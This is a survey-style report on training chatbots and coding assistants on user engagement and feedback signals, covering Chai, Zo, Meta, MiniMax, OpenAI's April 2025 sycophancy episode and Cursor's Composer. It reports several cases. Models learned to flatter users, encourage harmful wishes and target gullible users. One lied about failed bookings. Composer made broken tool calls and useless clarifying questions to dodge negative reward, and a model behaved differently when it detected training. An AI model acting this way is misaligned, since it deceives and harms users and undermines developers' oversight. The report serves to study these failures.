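Each percentage comes from a small sample of 200 messages. Under the "any reply" signal, controversial messages rose from 34 to 49. If the samples were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 16. For the rise in unfriendly messages, from 18 to 25, the figure is about one time in four. The evidence is stronger for the fall in controversial messages under the joy signal, from 34 to 17, because chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in 100.

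The language model GPT-3.5 judged the behaviours. It agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time, but even a small error rate matters when only 9% of messages are unfriendly. Five crowdworkers voted on which reply in each pair was better. When the researchers excluded replies that were off topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the joy signal's lead rose to 16.8 points and the 20-word signal's to 15.9, so people liked the joy signal's acceptable replies at least as much as the 20-word signal's.

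This doesn't show that Chai's characters became unfriendly. BlenderBot attracted many hostile users and political arguments, while Chai's users came for stories and role-play, so training on the same label could produce different habits in the two systems. A cheerful bot also has drawbacks. Pang and colleagues warn that discouraging controversy might keep people from discussing injustice or their own misfortunes.

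### Long sessions and regular visits to Zo

Microsoft's chatbot Zo provides earlier evidence that two measures of engagement can conflict. Zo presented itself as a 21-year-old woman and talked with over a million people between 2016 and 2019. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) analysed the complete chat logs of 2,000 of these users.

The 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than the average user, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average. Rewarding long sessions might therefore favour a different kind of conversation from rewarding return visits.

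Brinkman and Grudin stress that this is only a correlation. Zo remembered almost nothing from one session to the next, so people who had confided in it at length may have been disappointed when they returned. Averaging may also explain part of the pattern, since someone who came only once can reach the top tenth for average length with a single very long chat, whereas a regular user would need many.

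Some groups scored highly on both measures. The researchers had judges read each person's log and decide on their main motive, leaving out people who had barely tried the bot:

| Main motive | Share of users | Exchanges per session | Sessions per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a "girlfriend" | 2.1% | 40.4 | 10.2 |
| Friendship | 5.1% | 22.8 | 12.2 |
| Trolling | 16.1% | 18.9 | 4.7 |
| Conversation for its own sake | 31.2% | 17.7 | 4.0 |
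| Games and other built-in skills | 11.9% | 7.5 | 3.3 |

The "girlfriend" group contained only about 30 people, so its averages are uncertain. But the table suggests which users would have the most influence if a developer trained a bot like Zo to increase the amount of conversation. Many of the friendship users appeared to be young people who complained of having no friends or of being bullied, and some reacted very badly when Zo seemed unkind. They may have visited often because Zo comforted them, because they had nobody else to talk to, or both. Training on their conversations would also risk audience overfitting.

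Anger counted as engagement too. Some people did little except curse at Zo, and when it stopped replying for a while, they usually got angrier and carried on. In one organised attack, more than 900 trolls posted almost 200,000 messages over six days. Daily message counts alone would not have distinguished the attack from the release of a popular new feature. The team noticed it because users' vocabulary changed suddenly.

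### Training at Meta, MiniMax and Character.AI

*CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase engagement. The developers tracked *breadth*, which is how regularly people used the characters during a test, and *depth*, which is how much people used them if they used them at all. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

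The developers could not train directly on these measures, because they describe a whole group of users over a week and don't show which replies affected the result. Their main reward model instead learned from trained annotators' judgements of which replies were more engaging. Other models predicted whether users would send another message within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up.

In 70.7% of comparisons, a reward model trained on public conversations scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's. The usual range was 50% to 65%. A reward model trained on internal conversations scored them higher in only 43.7% of comparisons. When real users talked to version 12, engagement breadth hardly changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Ibarz and colleagues found the same pattern in Atari games, where predicted reward rose as real scores fell. Meta's developers responded by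 trying to keep the win rate from the public-conversation reward model below 65%, and engagement rose again in later versions.

Meta's thumbs-up model learned to favour flattery because users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people and characters exchange thanks and compliments. The developers compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The model rewarded farewells regardless of their quality, whereas Chai's main label penalised them regardless of quality. Meta's model also preferred long answers to useful questions, because users tended to skip the thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question and to give it after the final answer.

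Habits can also spread when the reward model does not reward them. The developers removed every emoji from replies before scoring them, so the reward model could not reward emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps. The developers concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the training conversations. Repeatedly training a model on logs from its own product could amplify other habits in the same way.

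To limit audience overfitting, the developers capped each character, however popular, at 3% of the conversations in the training data. They also found that choosing training examples with low reward scores gave them four times too many romantic and role-play conversations, partly because longer conversations tended to score lower. They switched to choosing examples where the scores of different replies varied most.

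In one A/B test, training on conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training on conversations with older versions. Reward models became outdated quickly. Those trained on earlier batches predicted annotators' choices in later live chats only 50% to 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

MiniMax goes further than Meta in using behaviour as a reward. In an account of its MiniMax-M2-her model, the company says that it trains on retries and time spent, then releases the new model and repeats the process. It found that session duration predicts satisfaction well and that the number of turns predicts it less well. It filters out low-quality signals before training and stops when replies become less varied, often by the second pass through the data. The account includes no measurements of how this training changed users' behaviour or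 the characters' replies.

The company also describes a problem that short A/B tests can miss. Regular users get used to how a character speaks, so a new model can feel wrong to them even if newcomers would prefer it. A model trained to please the average user would also remove the quirks that draw fans to unusual characters.

Less is public about Character.AI. Its investor a16z, when announcing its backing, praised the company's ability to hold people's attention and the value of feeding user data back into a product. According to a summary on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Character.AI's Kaiju models went through reinforcement learning based on user feedback to prepare them for release. The summary doesn't specify what the feedback was, so we can't conclude from it that the company trained the models to prolong conversations.

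### Effects on users

The A/B tests by Chai and Meta show that companies can increase the use of chat characters by training on, or selecting for, engagement. Most of the evidence on whether this harms people concerns the use of AI companions in general.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users twice, and 439 people completed the second survey. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, which the researchers link to less contact with other people. People who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey tended to report more companionship and self-disclosure at the second. This fits the worry that heavy use leads to heavier use. But some people may have turned to chatbots because their social lives were already getting worse, and the study did not compare characters trained in different ways.

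If the companies asked users about their well-being during A/B tests, they could separate the effects of training from the effects of using chatbots in general. A week would probably be too short, but Chai's 30-day tests might be long enough to show some effects.

Replika, a service on which people create virtual partners, shows how easily different complaints can be confused. Italy banned it in early 2023. Brinkman and Grudin write that it had few limits on sexual role-play, collected personal information and did not enforce its age restrictions. These are serious failings, but they concern safeguards and privacy, and would have been failings even if Replika had never trained a model on its users' reactions.

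When Replika then blocked explicit conversations, some users complained that the change had damaged their mental health. Their complaints suggest strong attachment, though they don't measure harm. Before the change, these users would have counted as successes on a retention chart.

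## Assistants trained on thumbs-up and other reactions, 2024–2025

General assistants give advice, answer questions and make bookings, and users often can't tell whether an assistant has done these things well. In 2024, Williams and colleagues used simulated users to study what an assistant would learn from being trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on such ratings from real users, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Meta also published results in 2025 from training a model on the heart emojis that people gave its assistant.

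### A training loop with simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current version of the model talked with simulated users for one or two turns.
2. A second language model, playing the user, rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The program labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.
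4. It trained the model to make the liked replies more likely and the disliked ones less likely.

Out of 160 conversations, ten would count as liked and ten as disliked. The researchers used this indirect method because language models playing users were very bad at giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, as real people do. For the last step, they used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single replies labelled good or bad. Comparison methods need two replies to the same message, and a user who rates a reply has usually seen only one.

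The new version then went back to the first step, so the feedback was always on-policy. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

### What the model learned

The researchers built four settings in which they expected approval and good behaviour to conflict:

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the wish |
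| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, although the booking tool returned an error | Report success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if it had not tried |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | An opinion on a political question | Agree strongly with the view the question implied |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was thinking of selling medicines from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model praised the plan and explained how to hide it.

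Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on, even though the model tried new behaviour only through random variation in its replies and its earlier safety training discouraged most of the harmful strategies. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour also sometimes spread between settings. One model had been trained only to give advice, but it consistently lied about failed bookings when the researchers moved it to the booking setting.

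### Finding the users who can be swayed

In those experiments every simulated user was gameable. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an honest answer, so the researchers also ran the therapy setting with only 2% of users gameable. Before replying, the model saw a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The model learned to use these profiles to target the 2%.

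A hypothetical example shows why this strategy gets higher ratings. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and good advice 8. Encouragement then gets a higher average rating only when the chance that the user is gameable is above about 54.5%. Since only 2% of users are gameable, a model that couldn't tell users apart would do best by giving everyone good advice. But a clue that is 60 times as common among gameable users as among others raises that chance to about 55%, and a profile describing someone as gullible can be a much stronger clue.

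Selecting examples can also magnify a small group's influence. If the conversations of the 2% of users who are gameable all reached the top sixteenth, those users would supply 32% of the thumbs-up examples.

A model can learn to target gameable users from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In tests where half the users were gameable, the researchers made favourite colour the only difference between the two groups' profiles. The model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. When the opening messages gave no clue, the model could distinguish the two groups only by the conversation that followed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with other users, so people it misidentified as gameable also got bad advice.

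*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* proposes scoring replies with a reward model that uses each user's long-term history. This could help an assistant suit people's real preferences, but the assistant could also use that history to find the people whose approval is easiest to win.

Standard tests missed much of the harm. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied. That reasoning almost always justified harmful advice, such as advice to take drugs, as being for the user's own good.

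### Safety data and a judge that filters examples

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix examples from existing safety datasets into every round of training. In some runs, these examples made up 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

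The other remedy was to have a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the selected conversations before each round of training and remove those in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

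In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. A user who decides not to travel never finds out that the tool failed. The judge could see the error message and had been instructed to treat hiding an error as deception, yet it still let many of these conversations through.

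In the therapy and political settings, the model learned harmful behaviour even though the judge removed most of the clearly bad examples. The borderline examples that remained were much milder than the model's usual replies, so missed conversations don't fully explain the result. Each round rewarded the most agreeable replies that the judge would accept, which could move the model a little further towards harmful behaviour each time.

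### Are simulated users good enough?

No real people took part in the experiments, and Williams and colleagues agree that some of the settings are unrealistic. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and in the advice setting, simulated users who took up a harmful habit had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly. The researchers say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because the behaviour can emerge even if only a small minority of users reward bad replies. They also considered a test on real users too expensive and possibly unethical.

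This is a good answer to the claim that most people would not reward harmful advice. It isn't needed in the booking setting, where even sensible users cannot see the error. The finding is less convincing as a guide to ordinary use. All the therapy conversations were about harmful wishes, so the gameable users were 2% of people discussing such problems, and would be a much smaller share of everyone who uses an assistant. Every simulated user also gave a rating, whereas most real users give none, and it is unclear whether the most easily swayed people rate responses more or less often than others.

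### The ChatGPT update of 25 April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It also made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

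A small example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on signals that favour agreement, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9:

| Weight on signals that favour agreement | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two teams each make a change that moves 20% of the weight, training still favours the candid reply with either change alone, but favours flattery with both.

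OpenAI's account doesn't show that thumbs data alone caused the problem, because it includes no results from a version trained with the other changes but without the thumbs signal. That comparison would be the simplest way to separate the causes.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, but that test relied on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on such measures whether its answers are better or just more flattering. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

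On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account a few days later, the company said it would:

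- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to testers' impressions
- let some volunteers try new versions before release
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The commitment to stop launches most directly addresses what went wrong, because the testers had noticed a problem that the company's measurements missed. It depends on managers being willing to reject a version that users appear to prefer.

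### What later reporting added

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of the April version, which staff called HH, to those of other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too quick to validate people and to keep conversations going. Before the release, employees set up an internal channel to discuss the problem.

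According to the same article, OpenAI's teams examined what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This puts more blame on user feedback than the company's public account did, but the article gives no details of how the teams reached that conclusion. It also reports that GG, the March version that OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too, which the thumbs signal added in April can't explain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had been too flattering.

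OpenAI also showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices, according to people involved in the training who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* for an article republished by To Vima. They said that colleagues credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. If they are right about the training, removing the thumbs signal would have left much of the influence of users' preferences in place.

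This reporting also makes the promise to value long-term satisfaction look harder to keep. Daily return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and HH did well on it. OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is reasonable for someone who returns with a new coding problem each morning, but people losing touch with reality also came back daily, some for hours at a time. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show how serious the harm can be, but they don't show how much of it came from any particular training signal.

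GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less validating. Some users found it cold, and OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again, a decision OpenAI (2026) attributes to feedback from a subset of those customers. By the time the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. One of them told the *Journal* that it had talked him out of suicide. A small group with strong feelings had influenced what the company offered, this time through public complaints rather than a reward model.

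More evidence may emerge in court, including internal test results that could show how much each change contributed. In June 2026 several US states sent OpenAI a subpoena that covered user engagement and sycophantic behaviour, among other subjects (Ynetnews, *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*). In October eight states sued, alleging that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states have yet to prove their allegations, and OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for younger users.

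### How strongly people reward agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that people's preference for flattery is weaker and more uneven than the April episode might suggest. The study used a language model to grade how far replies agreed with users in three collections of human choices: HH-RLHF, with choices by crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, with votes from the public; and Community Alignment, with choices by paid annotators in five countries.

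The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one:

| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

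Much of this preference is harmless, because an assistant should agree with people who are right. The worrying figure is the 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people rated answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The three collections also differ in other ways, so whether raters asked the questions themselves may not explain the whole difference.

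Even a weak preference can have a large effect if a developer trains hard on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard training objective, whose ideal result is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y))

Here π₀ is the original model's probability of giving reply y to message x, π is the probability after training, r is the learned reward, and β is how hard the developer pushes for reward. Suppose that 55% of the time, people choose a reply that agrees with a false belief over an otherwise equally good reply that corrects it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing reply gets a reward 0.20 higher than the correcting one. A model that originally agreed 20% of the time would then agree 41% of the time with β at 5, and 65% with β at 10. A model that gave the false belief a very low probability, and so originally agreed only 1% of the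 time, would still agree less than 3% of the time with β at 5.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from replies that agree with the user to stop sycophancy from increasing. In this example the penalty would be 0.20. A developer would have to limit it to cases where the user was wrong, which is easier to establish for arithmetic than for a quarrel between friends.

Memory can make sycophancy worse after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general effect.

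### Meta's training on heart emojis

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public results from training a general assistant on real reactions. Users of Meta AI can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. The researchers chose this signal partly because it was easy to interpret and correlated with continued use. New users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point larger share of messages on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The equivalent figure for thumbs-up was 5%. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may both give hearts and come back.

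Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get one, and counted every message without a heart as a negative example. A correct answer that someone copied into an essay without giving it a heart therefore counted against the assistant's style of answering. Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so people who used the assistant for these had the most influence on the reward.

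Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. Those versions had not been trained on the reward model, so this didn't show whether the score would still predict hearts once a model was trained to raise it.

Meta then trained three versions of a larger model. All used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), with different weights for hearts. Each version answered at least a million messages in an A/B test:

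| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% gain means about 280 more per million messages. The moderate version's gain, about 97 per million, is much less certain. Its margin of error runs from 7 to 187, and even that may be too narrow, because the calculation treats messages as independent when one person can send many.

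The aggressive version had learned to say goodbye, and did so again and again when a user typed gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, since people often gave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The moderate version had a milder form of the habit, and answered one greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

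Goodbyes probably account for little of the 28%. If the extra goodbyes earned hearts at twice the average rate, as in the training data, they would have raised total hearts by about 2%. Farewells without the word "bye" may have added more. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. Some of that gain may reflect a real improvement, because people looking for company may well prefer a cheerful assistant.

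*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that tuning models for warmth raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user stated a belief. The experiment tuned models for warmth directly, so it doesn't show that Meta's version became less accurate, though that version's loss of helpfulness is consistent with a drop in accuracy.

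The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a response that refuses their request. Removing such examples from its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

Han and colleagues considered the moderate version a good compromise, and found that trying several weights effectively limited the gaming. For future work, they suggested a stricter rule that rewards likely hearts only when a reply already scores highly for helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn the reward when the user was leaving, but not when the user had just said hello.

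## Assistants retrained continually on what users do

Meta trained its heart-seeking assistants once and then compared them. Cursor, the company behind a widely used AI code editor, repeats the whole process several times a day for Composer, a model that reads and edits a programmer's files, runs commands and answers questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a reinforcement learning (RL) cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the editor is now called Grok Build.

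### A new version every five hours

Each cycle has four steps:

1. The editor records how people respond to the current version, and the company's software converts those responses into rewards.
2. A training program uses billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from these sessions to adjust the model's weights.
3. The company runs the new version through its test suites to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
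4. If the results are good, the company releases the new version and starts again.

Most sessions are short, so Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The feedback is mainly implicit. Cursor doesn't publish a full list of its signals, but part of the reward depends on Composer's edits.

Companies train most coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues say that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, and training on live use avoids simulating either. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than with users. If so, good results on a test suite do not guarantee good behaviour after release.

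CursorBench, one of the test suites, contains tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median request is only 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two well-known public tests. The suite also measures code quality and how the model interacts with people. These features make it a realistic check, but it can only detect problems that someone has thought to measure.

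Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests. With live training, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are close to what the training probably rewards, so they would tend to improve even if something else got worse. Faster responses may explain some of the fall in dissatisfied messages.

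Cursor used this kind of training on Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types, before using it on Composer. Jackson and colleagues say it was highly effective on Tab, but give no figures. The results depend heavily on the choice of signal, as GitHub found with its rival tool, Copilot. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the share of suggestions that people accepted. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so the company began to count the characters that people accepted and kept. A new model raised that number by 20%.

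### Why the feedback has to be fresh

Frequent releases keep the data on-policy, or nearly so, which matters because training on old feedback can push a habit too far. Suppose users like Composer to explain its edits, but find it tiresome if it explains more than 40% of them. Composer starts by explaining 20%, and each update adds five percentage points. With fresh feedback, complaints begin when the share reaches 45%, and the next update reduces it. If the feedback is a day old, and so comes from about five versions earlier, the share reaches 70% before the complaints have any effect.

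Even fresh feedback is noisy, so each update needs a lot of it. Suppose 10% of sessions include a dissatisfied follow-up, and a new version lowers that share by a relative 3.13%, to 9.69%. The company would need more than 70,000 sessions with each version for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A small company could not collect that much feedback in five hours, and would have to update less often or learn from older data.

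### Avoiding bad feedback by not acting

Composer found two ways to avoid bad feedback, both of which involved not doing the work.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or access the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts could never earn a negative reward.

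Discarding an example can indirectly strengthen the behaviour in it. Suppose Composer makes a proper attempt at a hard task 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time. Most of the proper attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. If their probability falls to 80%, the probability of a broken call rises to 20%, although training never rewarded one. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples.

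The second way was harder to spot. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code that it had not written. A simple sum shows the incentive. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0:

| Chance that the user keeps the edit | Expected reward for editing | Reward for asking |
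|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.2 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 |

When the chance of a good edit is below 50%, asking is the better choice, even if the request is clear and the question is useless. A penalty of 0.3 per question would lower that threshold to 35%. The penalty need not discourage useful questions if training also gives them credit for what follows. If an answer raises the chance of a good edit from 40% to 90%, asking is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, compared with −0.2 for editing straight away.

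Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in Composer's reward kept the incentive from ever reversing, and that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they had not stepped in. They don't explain the quirk, but a reward that penalised bad edits and gave nothing for good ones would have this effect. Unless an edit was certain to succeed, its expected reward would be negative, so the model would do better to ask. Cursor noticed the fall in edits through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

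Cobot's designers had avoided this problem in 2000 by making silence one of the actions that users could reward or punish. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar safeguard for office and research assistants. The system scores an attempt zero if it doesn't produce the required files in a valid format, however good the rest looks.

Training with simulated users can also make an assistant ask too many questions. The developers of an assistant called Beam gave it tasks in which simulated customers left out necessary details, so it had to ask for them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the model then asked needless questions in other conversations. The developers added two automatic graders to its reward, and the questions became less frequent. One grader penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions,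 and the other penalised withholding an answer, for example by asking for clarification instead. Meta's training on hearts had roughly halved the number of follow-up questions, so user feedback can make them either more or less frequent.

### Whether real users make gaming harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step in collecting or processing the feedback may have a flaw. But they argue that gaming is more likely to be noticed, because real users are trying to get something done and will object, whereas in a simulation cheating just produces a higher score. Each attempt at gaming therefore helps developers find a flaw they need to fix.

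This argument works well for failures that users notice, since someone whose program won't run will usually complain or undo the edit. But that reaction also has to reach the training data. Cursor was discarding the examples with broken tool calls, so training could not use users' irritation to discourage those calls.

The clarifying questions are stronger evidence against the claim, because Cursor discovered the problem by tracking how often Composer made edits. A question seldom looks like a fault to users, who can't know that Composer asks more questions than it did last week, or that it could have done the job without asking.

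The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state. An edit with a security flaw may stay in a program for months and count as a success the whole time. A company can also monitor for cheating in simulations. In one kind of simulated task, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had removed from a program. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. Cursor caught this with automated monitoring tools, without needing user complaints.

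Such monitoring matters more when the cycle is this fast. OpenAI's testers noticed that the model seemed slightly off before the April 2025 ChatGPT update, but at nearly five versions a day, human testers would have little time to notice such a problem.

### Learning from the next message

A reward of −1 shows that something was wrong but not what, which the user's next message often explains. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use this message without turning it into a score. Their method relies on a language model often being able to correct a reply once it has seen the complaint.

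Their method shows the model the original conversation together with the user's later message, and measures how this changes the probability of each token in the reply it had already given:

A = log (probability with the later message / probability without it)

Training makes a token more likely in future if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user complains that only YES or NO was allowed. If the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.7 to 0.8 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.6 to 0.1, the values of A are +0.13 and −1.79, so training keeps the answer and discourages the extra words. This solves much of the credit assignment problem that made slaps hard to interpret in *Creatures*.

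Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on real conversations that people had held with older OpenAI models. One set of 14,000 came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. Another 14,000 were a random sample. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
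|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they came from ordinary conversations without ratings, and another model wrote the replies, which makes learning harder than it is from a model's own replies. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. When the researchers trained it to copy the assistant's replies in the same conversations instead, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so the improvement came from the users' messages, not the replies.

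The method can also adapt a model to one person. After a model had 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judging model preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But they warn that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. It also learns nothing from people who leave without replying, and users can't correct an answer they don't know is wrong.

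Cursor used a similar technique on Composer 2.5, but constructed the hints itself. A coding session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bad tool call hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake, then trained the model to match the resulting probabilities without the reminder.

### Learning from the finished code

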